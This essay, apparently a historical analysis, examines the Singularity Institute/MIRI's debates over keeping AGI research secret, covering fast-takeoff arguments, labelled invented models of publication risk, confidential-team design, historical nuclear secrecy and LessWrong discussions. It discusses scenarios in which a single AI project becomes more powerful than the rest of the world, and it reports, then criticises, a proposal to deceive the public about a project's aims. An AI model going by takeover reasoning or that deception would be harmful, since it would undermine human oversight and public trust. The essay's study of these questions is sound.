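Hanson objected to the idea that one AI could go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within weeks, without giving others a chance to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that his core argument would survive a takeoff of two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

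Later judgements of the early case for fast takeoff are mixed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that very high confidence in fast takeoff would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it "had significant gaps". Some people became more sympathetic to slow takeoff after others published arguments for it. The essay does not claim there is now a consensus against fast takeoff.

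In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Yudkowsky imagined an AGI that passed a Turing test covering every human ability a judge could probe in an hour's conversation. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still continuing two years later.

A slower takeoff would weaken the case for secrecy but not eliminate it. People would have more time to notice a careless project and stop it, so an additional one would do less harm. But if they failed to stop it, the result could be just as permanent.

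### How long would a secret last?

In 2000, Yudkowsky had assumed that he could reinvent anything a company hid from him, but by 2008 he had a reason to think that careless builders could not so easily reinvent what he hid from them. A commenter called Yvain had suggested, in the same thread, that he must have a lot of contempt for his competitors if he expected to beat them while taking so much longer. Yudkowsky answered that his 2000 self was about as able as a person could be while still charging ahead towards an unfriendly AI, and that his 2002 self was about as able as a person could be before he stopped of his own accord. He concluded that there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be" and still be that reckless.

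This is a more cautious version of his claim in 2000 that anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore could be trusted to steer. It no longer implies that publishing is safe, because if careless people can't find deep insights by themselves, a publication gives them the insights they lack.

But Yudkowsky admitted that he was "generalizing from one data point". Another commenter replied that intelligent people can care less about other people's lives, and gave oil executives as an example. An institution can also push a sensible employee into doing something he would not do alone. Either could lead a very able AGI builder to be very careless.

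Even a secret that nobody rediscovers may lose its value. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that a careless builder needs less brilliance as computers improve. A method that saves much computing is worth less to such a builder once computing is cheap.

Ideas also leak. Hanson listed leaks among the factors that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead, and he thought shared standards made leaks more useful to rivals. He thought farming and industry had spread relatively evenly mainly because information had become much leakier. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors but added that competitors share less when their values differ and when they are racing for a single great prize. He expected AI projects to cooperate less than Engelbart and his fellow scientists had. That would slow deliberate sharing, but employees who changed jobs could still take ideas with them.

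How long an insight stays secret also depends on how many people are looking for it. In the same 2008 thread, Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to name anyone who claimed to be working on AGI and was doing theoretical research. As far as he could tell, the theorists no longer expected their work to end in building an AGI. With so few people looking, a secret might have lasted a long time. Large companies now pursue AGI openly, so the same secret would probably not last as long.

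One rough modern indicator is the lag between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If open-weight developers soon match a closed model, its makers' secrets can't have held them back for long. But the lag only shows how long it took to match the model's performance, which may differ from how long it took to rediscover the ideas behind it. The followers may have used a different method or more computing power, so the original idea could still be secret. They may also have hired people who knew the idea or trained their model on the closed model's answers, and neither is independent rediscovery. And because the closed model was on sale, they knew its performance was possible, whereas a small institute that announces nothing gives its rivals no such hint.

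The Transformer also provides little evidence about how long an insight would stay unknown if its inventors kept it secret. It is the clearest case of a single design with a very large effect, but its inventors published it.

### What if the decision turns out to be wrong?

Withholding an idea leaves the option of publishing it later, but publication can't be undone. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* had been on the Web for about four years when he changed his mind in late 2002. He could have deleted the file, but that wouldn't have erased what its readers remembered.

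This is a good reason to wait when a little more thought might settle whether an idea is dangerous, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because silence also has permanent effects. Other researchers could lose a year working on a problem that someone has already solved. If a careless project finishes during that year, a safety idea it could have used will be published too late to help.

### An invented example

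Suppose that publishing an insight would raise a careful project's chance of success by 5 percentage points, because outsiders would correct the idea and build on it. Suppose also that publishing adds 1.5 points of catastrophe risk for each year by which it precedes independent rediscovery. These numbers are invented. If rediscovery would have come after *t* years, the net benefit of publishing is

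5 − 1.5*t*.

Publishing the insight does 7.5 points of harm if others would otherwise take five years to rediscover it, but only 1.5 points if they would take one year. The project should therefore withhold it in the first case and publish it in the second. The break-even point is 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3 years.

In practice nobody knows *t*. If one year and five years are equally likely, the average is three years, the expected loss is 4.5 points, and publishing is better by half a point. A small chance of a very long delay can reverse this. If there is a 10 per cent chance of twenty years and a 90 per cent chance of two, the average rises to 3.8 years and silence is better.

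Whether an insight is worth withholding also depends on the size of the field. Suppose one group working alone would take fifty years on average to find the idea, and that groups search independently at the same steady rate. Ten groups would then take five years on average, and fifty groups would take one. An insight worth withholding when there are ten groups would be worth publishing when there are fifty. Real groups read the same papers and get stuck on the same problems, so extra groups probably help less than this. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the debate when he denied that ten thousand researchers could do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

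The model gives a one-point gain in the careful project's chance of success the same value as a one-point drop in the chance of catastrophe. That is reasonable only if the careful project decides the outcome. If Legg was right to doubt that it would, and the chance is only one in two, the benefit falls to 2.5 points and the break-even point to about 1.7 years.

It also applies the same 1.5 points to every year. The true figure might be close to zero for a decade, while computers are too slow for anyone to use the idea, and then very high. In the debate, Yudkowsky mentioned a view he shared with the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, that general AI mostly doesn't work until all the parts are in place and then improves suddenly. If so, most insights are fairly harmless to publish but the last one is extremely dangerous, and the person who finds it may not know that it is the last.

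Finally, the model leaves out the possibility that publishing an alignment insight might also make careless builders safer. If it removed 0.5 points of risk a year, the net risk from publishing would fall to 1 point a year and the break-even point would move to five years. If it removed more than 1.5 points a year, publishing would be right however long the secret might have lasted. Nesov would put the reduction near zero for anything short of a full solution, and Legg would put it higher.

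## What would a confidential Friendly AI team have required?

The calculation above assumes that a project can keep an insight secret if it decides to. To do that, the Institute would have needed people who could build a Friendly AI and would stay quiet about their work for years. It wrote a lot about what those people should be like, but much less about how they would keep the secret.

### Choosing the people

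In about 2003, Yudkowsky wrote *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, a web page for would-be members of the team. He later explained that it was for people who wanted to write the AI itself, not for everyone who wanted to work at the Institute. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes passages in which he admits that he wrote much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away" and says he is tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful".

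The quoted passages are about talent, and none mentions confidentiality. In one, Yudkowsky expected some tasks to be "easily modularized away from deep AI issues", so that any good programmer could do them, and he thought this might leave a few places for "nongeniuses". These programmers would not have needed to know the most dangerous ideas, though he separated their work because they were less able, not to keep secrets.

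The Institute could not hire such a team soon. In the May 2004 issue of its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, it asked donors to provide a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The first major donor had pledged $2,000. The Institute said the AI project could not "responsibly begin" until his theory of Friendly AI was "sufficiently complete". If the theory contained dangerous ideas, somebody would have to keep them secret for years before a team existed to use them.

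At first, confidentiality depended mostly on Yudkowsky's discretion. According to a 2011 comment headed *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, Yudkowsky did a disproportionate share of the technical work, with a smaller contribution from a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, and was reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI.

Trustworthiness became an explicit requirement in 2012, when Muehlhauser set out a plan for building towards a Friendly AI team. He wanted mathematicians good enough to win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also had to be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. They had to be trustworthy because most of the work would be on AI architectures rather than Friendliness itself, and he thought those architectures could become more dangerous if they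 reached people who cared less about safety.

The requirement of commitment was also partly about secrecy. Muehlhauser worried that a hedge fund or Google might lure someone off the team "with all their potentially dangerous knowledge". The Institute could hardly have outbid either, so it needed people who would turn down a great deal of money. According to Open Philanthropy's February 2011 notes on the Institute's staff, its four full-time employees earned a total of about $226,000 a year, including Yudkowsky's $80,000.

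Muehlhauser admitted that the number of people on Earth who met all his criteria might be very close to zero, so he proposed training some. The Institute would find people with the mathematical ability, teach them about rationality and AI risk, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would then try out the most trustworthy and altruistic of these for three months and choose the best. He did not think it obvious that the Institute should host the team, but he argued that recruiting such people would be useful even if hosting the team turned out to be the wrong plan.

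One commenter doubted that the criteria were compatible. The commenter thought a highly rational person would probably choose to work on AI risk, but would be quite uncertain about it and ready to change their mind. This is a problem for a closed team, because someone who can be argued out of a bad design can also be argued out of the project, and would leave knowing its secrets. The same commenter wanted people who suspect a flaw in every idea, and asked who would catch the mistakes of the team's one philosopher if everyone else was a mathematician. A team that doesn't publish needs such people more, since it gives up most outside criticism.

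### What readers added

Readers sometimes remembered these texts as stricter than they were. One remembered Yudkowsky telling anyone with an IQ below 9,000 to do nothing except give money, on a page that turned out to be the one for seed AI programmers. When others asked about it, the reader said that the figure was his own interpretation and that he didn't think the page mentioned IQ.

In his plan, Muehlhauser gave a reason to be careful with architecture work, and in his proposal of the same year he wanted to keep "much" of the research agenda secret, not all of it. One reader understood the Institute to be "explicitly saying" that it would not release any advance it made in AGI, and worried that this would put off donors. A reader could fairly infer that the Institute would withhold most of its advances in AGI, but Muehlhauser did not propose withholding all of them.

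The meaning of "trustworthy" was also unclear. The commenter who had doubts about the criteria asked whether it meant something like psychological stability. Another took it to mean that a member would not take the team's ideas or code to Google. That reading fits Muehlhauser's worries, but it is narrow, because a loyal member can still be careless with a laptop.

### Keeping the secret

Muehlhauser's plan dealt with whom to choose but did not settle the rules the team would work under. The Institute knew it had not solved these problems. A workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit produced a list of questions that included how much a Friendly AI team would have to spend on security. Participants also wondered whether the team could work on a seastead, a floating settlement outside any country's territory.

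The team would have had to decide how much to tell each person. The safest arrangement is to tell people only what they need for their own task. That works for tools, and Yudkowsky told a questioner in July 2001 that the Institute might open-source their development. It works less well for the AI itself if, as he argued in 2008, doing the right thing "is not a module", because someone designing one part of the mind would have to understand how the rest of it keeps its goals. So the core researchers would probably have had to know nearly everything.

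After the Institute became MIRI, it was still unclear how many people such a team would need. In an online exchange headed *Do you think the question in the OP is significantly and immediately policy-relevant?*, someone on MIRI's side hoped to learn how "outsourceable" the work was. If it turned out to be less subtle than Yudkowsky expected, MIRI could ask Google, which another text treats as a threat to the secret, to help with most of it.

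The team would also have had to plan for departures. In 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted his engineers to be free to resign together and take the whole project with them. A confidential team needs to forbid departing members from taking the work with them, but it can't really enforce that rule because they will remember what they learned. A nondisclosure agreement lets the employer sue after a leak, but suing helps little if the leak can't be undone. The Institute also couldn't simply have barred people from joining a rival, because California, where it was then based, generally does not enforce such contracts.

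Muehlhauser proposed picking people who would not want to leave, and he also suggested an endowment to guarantee the core researchers' funding. But if the Institute had kept only the best few candidates after his three-month trial, the others would have gone home with whatever they had learned. It could have given candidates only problems from its list of safe topics, but then it would not have seen how they handled the dangerous ones.

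The chance of keeping a secret depends heavily on who is chosen to know it. Suppose everyone who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. Ten people then have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years (0.99 to the power of 100). If two of the ten leave each year and two newcomers replace them, 28 people know the secret by the tenth year, and the chance drops to about 15 per cent. If better selection cuts each person's risk to 0.1 per cent a year, the chance rises to 83 per cent, even with the same turnover.

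These figures are invented, and the risks are not independent. One bitter argument about whether to switch the machine on could turn several loyal people into potential leakers at once. Still, the example shows why Muehlhauser cared so much about character, and why keeping a team small doesn't help much if its members keep changing.

His plan gave no date or event that would end the secrecy. Success might have ended it, since nobody would need to fear a careless rival once a Friendly AI was protecting everyone. A team that gave up or ran out of money would be a harder case. Its members would then hold ideas they believed to be dangerous, with no project to justify keeping them and no salary to keep the group together.

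### An "operationally adequate" project

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the fullest later account of such a project. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, and MIRI published a relatively unedited draft on 30 May 2022. MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted in the comments, defines an operationally adequate project as one with strong operational security, research closure, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources, and a heavy emphasis on alignment.

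Of the first two items, operational security, or "opsec", keeps outsiders from taking a project's information, and research closure keeps the project's own researchers from giving it away. A project can have one without the other. A laboratory with guards at the door may publish everything, and half a dozen friends may tell nobody about their work but discuss it over ordinary email. The Institute's texts of 2003 and 2012 were mostly concerned with research closure, or with finding people who would make it easier.

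The definition also includes requirements unrelated to secrecy. A project that kept its ideas perfectly secret would still be inadequate if its commander wanted to rule the world. Whether outsiders could tell an adequate project from an inadequate one is a separate problem.

MIRI thought that an adequate project would need a lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety. But in the online exchange about outsourcing, the person on MIRI's side had predicted that if MIRI or a successor built a Friendly AI first, it "sure as heck" would not be with a big lead. Secrecy can only protect a lead that a team already has, and a closed team may well move more slowly because fewer people can help. In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions for adequacy, though it saw various ways one might.

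By then, the confidential team could belong to another organization. The summary allows for anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration, and MIRI hoped to share its insights with leading developers. More people would then have to keep the secret, and MIRI could choose some of them only by choosing which developers to share with.

The summary also suggests a point at which secrecy might end. The project would build an AGI with only the abilities needed to end the "acute risk period", the years in which someone might destroy the world with AGI. Humanity would then have a stable period to decide its long-run future without hurry. If nobody could build a catastrophic AGI anymore, the main reason for withholding the research would be gone, but MIRI did not say the project would then publish it.

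Bensinger said that *Six Dimensions* had been high on some staff members' list of things to release for years, but that they repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they liked. He added that MIRI had become less confident about the best path and now thought more candid conversation would help. Without his explanation, the delay could look like an example of MIRI's secrecy, and one reader welcomed the release of something the organisation had "originally felt it couldn't" make public.

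### Szilard and the graphite

The physicist Leo Szilard set the best precedent for scientists keeping results secret without a government order. News of nuclear fission reached the United States in January 1939. Szilard saw that if a splitting uranium atom released neutrons, these might split more atoms in a chain reaction, which Germany might use to make a bomb. He asked other physicists to withhold their results.

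The first attempt failed within months. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both then at Columbia University, were willing to delay their papers, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was not. In March the group published evidence of the extra neutrons, and in April an estimate of how many each fission released. The Columbia physicists then published too. Within days of the April paper, German scientists were writing to their government about the possibilities.

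A year later, Szilard had more success keeping a single measurement secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many, and experiments at Columbia in 1940 showed that pure graphite would work. Szilard wanted to withhold the absorption figure. Fermi disliked the idea, but their senior colleague George Pegram decided against publishing. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the absorption in early 1941, probably with contaminated graphite, and got a value that was much too high. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor working.

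This is an impressive example of a withheld result that may have changed history, but the secrecy worked only because Bothe, a very good physicist, made a mistake. He had found the right question without help and would have found the answer with a purer sample. At least one German physicist did suspect impurities, and the cost of purifying graphite may also have influenced the decision. The American figure might have corrected Bothe's error, so withholding it probably helped, though it is hard to say by how much.

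The two episodes suggest that a small group can keep its own result secret but has great trouble keeping everyone else's results secret. This is mildly encouraging for a Friendly AI team, which would need to control only itself as long as nobody else was close to the same idea. But the graphite figure was a simple number that a laboratory could leave unpublished while it carried on with its work. A deep insight into the design of minds would affect everything the team did, and its members would have to avoid hinting at it whenever they talked to other researchers.

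Withholding papers can also reveal that secret work is under way. American physicists did eventually arrange with journals to withhold papers more widely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### The Manhattan Project

When critics said that secret research does not work, supporters of the Institute could point to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It shows that a closed project can solve an extremely hard technical problem. One critic replied that the example was misleading because the project employed a sizeable fraction of the physicists in the Western world and let them talk to each other. It needed less outside review because so many possible reviewers already worked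 on it.

The critic was right about the scientists, but the project as a whole restricted information more tightly. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their jobs required, and most of the roughly 125,000 workers at its peak did not know they were helping to make a bomb. At the Los Alamos laboratory, J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion among the scientists and held a regular colloquium for them. The split between these scientists and the other workers resembles Yudkowsky's division between core researchers and programmers with separable tasks. A team of ten could discuss its work just as openly, but without hundreds of experts to take part.

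The project also leaked, despite guards, censored mail and the threat of prison. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, still a teenager, volunteered information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

Fuchs and Hall acted from conviction, not for money. Another commenter in the argument about the Institute compared their case to a secret AI project, and suggested that people in such a project might develop all sorts of qualms. Muehlhauser's criteria offer little protection against leaks of this kind. Altruism and indifference to money might make a person refuse an offer from Google, but they would not stop someone from leaking the work after coming to believe that the team was about to do something terrible,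 or that the world had a right to know.

Even a peaceful departure was awkward. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues his real reason for going. The government could impose that condition in wartime and expect him to keep to it, but the Institute could only have asked a departing researcher to stay silent.

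The Institute did have one advantage over Groves. A defender of secrecy pointed out that the Manhattan Project faced a huge, organised enemy that could send spies, whereas the Institute did not face one "yet". A charity that almost nobody takes seriously can keep a secret with modest precautions. But that protection depends on the work seeming unimportant, and a team visibly close to building an AGI would lose it when its secrets were most valuable.

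## Why publish so much about rationality while withholding work on AGI?

While the Institute hoped for a team that would keep its ideas secret, Yudkowsky was publishing almost every day. He started writing essays for Overcoming Bias in 2006. He says on his website that he posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009 and got around a quarter of a million page views a month. He had suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and he called the experiment "a smashing success". In early 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community blog where readers could post their own essays, and moved his old posts there.

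Most of the essays are about how people reason and how they go wrong. About half of them belong to linked series, or "sequences", with titles such as "How to Actually Change Your Mind", according to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*. An edited collection came out as an ebook in 2015. LessWrong presents the online edition, Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, as an introduction to the ideas behind both the site and MIRI.

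### What the essays were for

In 2008 an anonymous reader who claimed to be paying Yudkowsky to make a Friendly AI demanded to know why he was blogging when he was supposed to be saving the world. Yudkowsky answered, in the comments under *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (Yudkowsky, 2008), that the Institute had "a human-resources problem and a PR problem" and that eight years of haphazard attempts to fix them had failed. So he was writing out the basics in full and planned to eventually turn them into a book, which teenagers would read before going on to other books and coming to work for the Institute seven years later.

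This is a very slow way to hire people, but no university course produced the kind of researcher that the Institute wanted.

Yudkowsky gave another reason in a 2011 interview. After years of failing to get people involved, he had decided that they lacked the background to follow the advanced arguments. He joked that AI research could not compete for donations with a society for treating rare diseases in cute kittens unless donors had heard of scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore the size of a problem. In a well-known survey, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and only $88 to save 200,000. Someone who reasons like this will care only slightly more about a disaster that kills everybody than about one that kills thousands.

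People also made mistakes about AI itself. Yudkowsky complained that they asked what AIs would do as if AIs were a single foreign tribe. He wanted them to picture a huge space of possible minds, with all human minds in one tiny dot. A reader who understands this has less reason to assume that an AI will be kind or greedy just because people are.

The essays did bring people to the Institute. Salamon (2009) reported in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that 15 LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara, working on the Institute's projects. But in the 2011 discussion of the Institute's perceived and actual lack of rigor, one participant pointed out that several years of blogging had not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. The reply was that very talented people in mathematics and computer science were interested, and some had started doctorates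 in AI, but there was not much of a team or research programme for them to join, a problem that more readers would not have solved.

### Where the Institute drew the line

The Institute does not seem to have written down a rule covering both the essays and the secrecy. The nearest thing is a February 2011 conversation, which Open Philanthropy has put online, between the Institute's staff and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The staff told him about Yudkowsky's two planned books on rationality, and about "evangelism" that would prepare the way for a Friendly AI team. When he asked for impressive achievements such as patents or commercial inventions, they answered that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission.

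The implied rule is to teach people how to think and why AI is dangerous, but not how to build it. This makes sense if better reasoning makes people more careful, as Yudkowsky believed it had made him in 2002. Publishing work on rationality might then lead a careless builder to stop, while publishing a better design would only bring the disaster sooner.

Karnofsky doubted that the rule had to be so strict. He suggested that a group with unique insights into AGI could develop and sell innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff disagreed, though they said they were still discussing the question. Later events support their caution. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, and it became the basis of large language models. It would have been hard to tell from that application that the Transformer mattered for AGI.

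Outsiders could also misread how open the Institute claimed to be. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a recruiting post on LessWrong, called the Institute "a very open community" to encourage nervous applicants, not to promise that it would publish research.

### Essays close to AI theory

Some of the essays are hard to place on either side of the line. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how well a mind gets what it wants. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the mind prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it achieves. If *n* outcomes out of *N* are that good, its optimisation power is

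log₂(*N*/*n*) bits.

A mind that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, and one that only gets into the top half scores 1 bit.

This theory of intelligence isn't much use for building an AGI. It offers a way to compare minds, as horsepower does for engines, but doesn't explain how to make one. And nobody could actually list and rank the possible outcomes of a real-world action.

Yudkowsky also described good thinking as Bayesian inference, which means revising a belief in proportion to how strongly the evidence favours it. His standard example was a medical test. Suppose 1 per cent of women have a disease, and the test detects 80 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Because healthy women are so much more numerous, a woman who tests positive has only about a 7.8 per cent chance of having the disease, far lower than most people guess.

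The theorem behind this calculation dates from the eighteenth century, so explaining it gave nothing away. But Yudkowsky argued in another essay, *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), that any mind that arrives at the truth must be doing something Bayesian underneath, however it appears to work. That is a hint about where to look for the principles of intelligence. If AGI depends on a few deep insights, as he believed, a good hint could help someone careless a great deal. He listed "Bayes-structure" beside quantum mechanics among the world's deep hidden truths, though in a joking passage.

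The companies that built the large language models relied mainly on neural networks and huge amounts of text and computing power. There is little sign that they needed Yudkowsky's account of Bayes. The hint was probably harmless, but he could not have known this in 2008, and by his own assumptions he was taking a small risk.

He was also willing to describe the problems he was trying to solve. In the 2011 interview, he explained that a self-improving AI would have to decide whether to trust its own proofs before rewriting itself. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult, because no consistent proof system at least as strong as basic arithmetic can show that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky said a solution would let builders know that their AI would keep its original goals, whatever those were.

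Someone building AGI who reads about the difficulty learns that it exists, and may lose some time to it, but still has to solve it. This suggests a more precise rule, under which the Institute could publish the questions and withhold some of the answers. But choosing the right question can be most of the work. In the same interview, Yudkowsky estimated that 95 per cent of the difficulty in his research would be working out which theorem was true and worth proving.

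Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson raises a different problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, two essays in their collection, Yudkowsky argued about how fast an AI might improve and gave no instructions for building one. But if he was right, he was also telling ambitious readers that the first successful project could become more powerful than everyone else combined.

### Did the warnings attract builders?

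Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks that Yudkowsky's warnings had this effect. On 3 February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in full in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

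Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had been publicly attacking people like him. His claim about DeepMind has some support. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, but he could have made that personal introduction without writing any essays. One of the founders, Legg, was already an AGI researcher when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, so the essays did not draw him into the field. He stayed in it despite the argument about danger.

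Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes the charge more general, arguing that people who spread the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and extremely powerful inspired the companies they now fear. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) likewise accuses them of doing their best to accelerate what they warn about. "Doing their best" is unfair to people who were trying to prevent a catastrophe, but they may have accelerated it anyway.

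Yudkowsky has made a narrower admission, in an undated remark on the quotation site Quotewise. He said that OpenAI came out of a conference about the risk of AI disaster, and he called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". But he was blaming the people who responded to the warning, not his own decision to give it. A LessWrong commenter has claimed that Yudkowsky also admitted that his efforts had made the situation dramatically worse. The commenter gave no quotation, and another commenter only vaguely remembered something like it.

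The second commenter also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to regret DeepMind and OpenAI, since without them AGI might have come from a financial firm or a large company with even less interest in safety. This can't be tested. Altman and his colleagues might also have become interested in AGI through other writers, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had a much larger audience.

Still, the evidence raises a problem for the rule. None of these people says that a builder took a design from Yudkowsky's essays. If his publications did harm, it was by spreading the argument that AI is powerful and dangerous, which the Institute thought everyone should hear.

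### The reader with ideas about AI

In about 2010, a LessWrong user began a series of posts about his ideas on AI. A commenter advised him not to publish them and to work instead within the Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, or another group that took a responsible approach to AGI. The commenter expected such a group to share its insights only after a long probation and a promise to stay for life. He had no authority to speak for the Institute, which had rejected his applications to be a visiting fellow and an unpaid volunteer.

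Another reader called this "security through obscurity", a computing term for a system that is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. A group that hides its work has to hope that it is on the right track and that nobody else finds the same idea. The reader preferred to discuss AI openly on LessWrong, where people who cared about Friendliness could make it central to the discussion.

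The commenter replied that obscurity is a mistake when a well-tested public method is available, but that no such method existed for building a safe AGI. He compared the problem to the Cold War, when American firms needed government permission to export advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc. His first point is good, but the comparison is weaker because export controls were legally binding and covered physical goods, whereas LessWrong could only ask its users to be quiet.

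A third participant did not want any public discussion of how to build an AI even if the chance of a hard takeoff were only 0.1 per cent. He cited an argument that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years.

This argument can justify publishing as well as silence. Suppose that the chance of a hard takeoff is 0.1 per cent, and that one series of blog posts has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. Withholding the posts then reduces the risk by one part in a billion, which on these figures is worth a delay of about a year. But if the posts have the same chance of helping someone make an AI safe, publishing them is worth just as much. We can't tell from the size of the stakes which effect is larger.

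The discussion then turned to whose opinion on hard takeoff should count. The commenter gave less weight to AGI researchers, because they had invested years in their careers, and wanted to check that outside experts such as philosophers and economists had learned the basics of the field. An opponent objected that this would exclude nearly everyone who wasn't "an AGI amateur like you". The exchange shows how an argument for secrecy can limit who is allowed to question it.

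### Should people talk about self-improving AI at all?

The post *Self-improving AGI* (2011) started a dispute about publicity. The poster accepted that talk of self-improving AI was harmless at the time, because outsiders thought it was science fiction. But he thought they might believe it in a decade or two, and he predicted outrage and possibly violence if they did. He wanted LessWrong's members to consider keeping a low profile before then.

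He argued that if the public decides whether to release an AGI, someone has to persuade billions of people, which he thought was hopeless. Otherwise, he argued, public opinion is only something to manage, and telling people about the project may make that harder. He favoured an international effort modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and suggested that its members pretend to be building a roughly human-level AI.

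So he was worried about a backlash, not leaked designs. Yudkowsky had considered the same danger in 2000, when he hoped almost nobody outside Silicon Valley would pay attention. By 2011, after years of his public essays, his followers were debating whether to return to this position.

One reader objected that mistakes in code become rarer when more people can look at it, which is why cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure. The reader also argued that secret teams would be less likely to warn each other. If three teams each discovered a different way in which an AGI can seem nice and turn out not to be, they would need to combine their findings to avoid all three mistakes. People who discovered that a project had lied would also not trust it again. The reader added that the poster had already made himself a liability to any project he joined by recommending deception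 in public.

The last objection is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on any theory of AI. A group can refuse to answer questions about a design and remain honest, but once it calls a superintelligence a human-level AI, people have little reason to believe its assurances about safety, even the true ones. The poster agreed with the other two objections but still thought the public would never consent. He also agreed that outreach was fine for the time being, because it attracted supporters and the people who rejected the idea didn't bother to oppose it.

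### Secrecy for other reasons

LessWrong began with a ban on discussing the Singularity and AGI, which lasted until the end of April 2009. Users called them the topics that must not be named, as LessWrong's *Topic That Must Not Be Named* records, and gave the Institute a similar nickname. The site's stated reason for the ban was to prevent "topic drift" while the community was getting started. A ban of only a couple of months fits that explanation much better than an early attempt to hide dangerous ideas.

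*To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* has an even more misleading title. In the essay, Yudkowsky imagined a world in which robed cults guard physics books and make people pass frightening initiations to read them. He argued that people value what is scarce. Because anyone is allowed to study science, they assume it can't be very important, and they join cults that promise hidden truths instead. He said he was "not seriously proposing" to make science secret, at least not at the moment. He wanted readers to imagine the robes and vaults so that they would give real knowledge the respect it deserved.

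In the imaginary world of Yudkowsky's essay, people hide natural selection to make more of them want to learn about it, not because it is dangerous. The Institute withheld its work on AGI so that fewer people would learn about it. In a 2012 discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, a reader assumed that the Institute had adopted its policy from the essay just because Yudkowsky had written it. Another replied that hiding ideas to keep them secret is different from hiding them to spread them, and the first reader conceded the point.

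In July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post for yet another reason, and he banned discussion of it for several years. In the post, a user called Roko had suggested that a future AI might have a motive to punish people who had thought about it and failed to help create it, so merely learning of the idea could put someone at risk. Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had earned enough trust to be believed about a danger he could not explain without spreading it. Others said that intelligent people are often wrong, and that the censorship made Friendly AI look ridiculous to outsiders. The removal made the idea far better known than the post alone probably would have. The idea came to be called "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a glance.

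### Were the two policies consistent?

The Institute could consistently teach probability and withhold a design for an AGI, just as a chemist can teach a class and refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. The rule was unclear in borderline cases, as is any rule that depends on guessing what readers will do with an idea. Its weaker part was the assumption that warnings were safe to publish. To be consistent, the Institute would also have had to estimate how many readers of its warnings would respond by trying to build an AGI first.

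The policies also conflicted, because the essays were supposed to attract researchers, and good researchers want to see technical work before they join a group. During the 2011 discussion of the Institute's rigor, one participant argued that LessWrong's open debates on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, had made significant progress and created a pool of interested people. Some of them became the Institute's research associates. Given those debates, another reader exaggerated in complaining that the ban on Roko's idea had ruined LessWrong for any deep discussion of Friendly AI or decision theory. But secrecy did deprive the Institute of some of the work that would have impressed the researchers it wanted.

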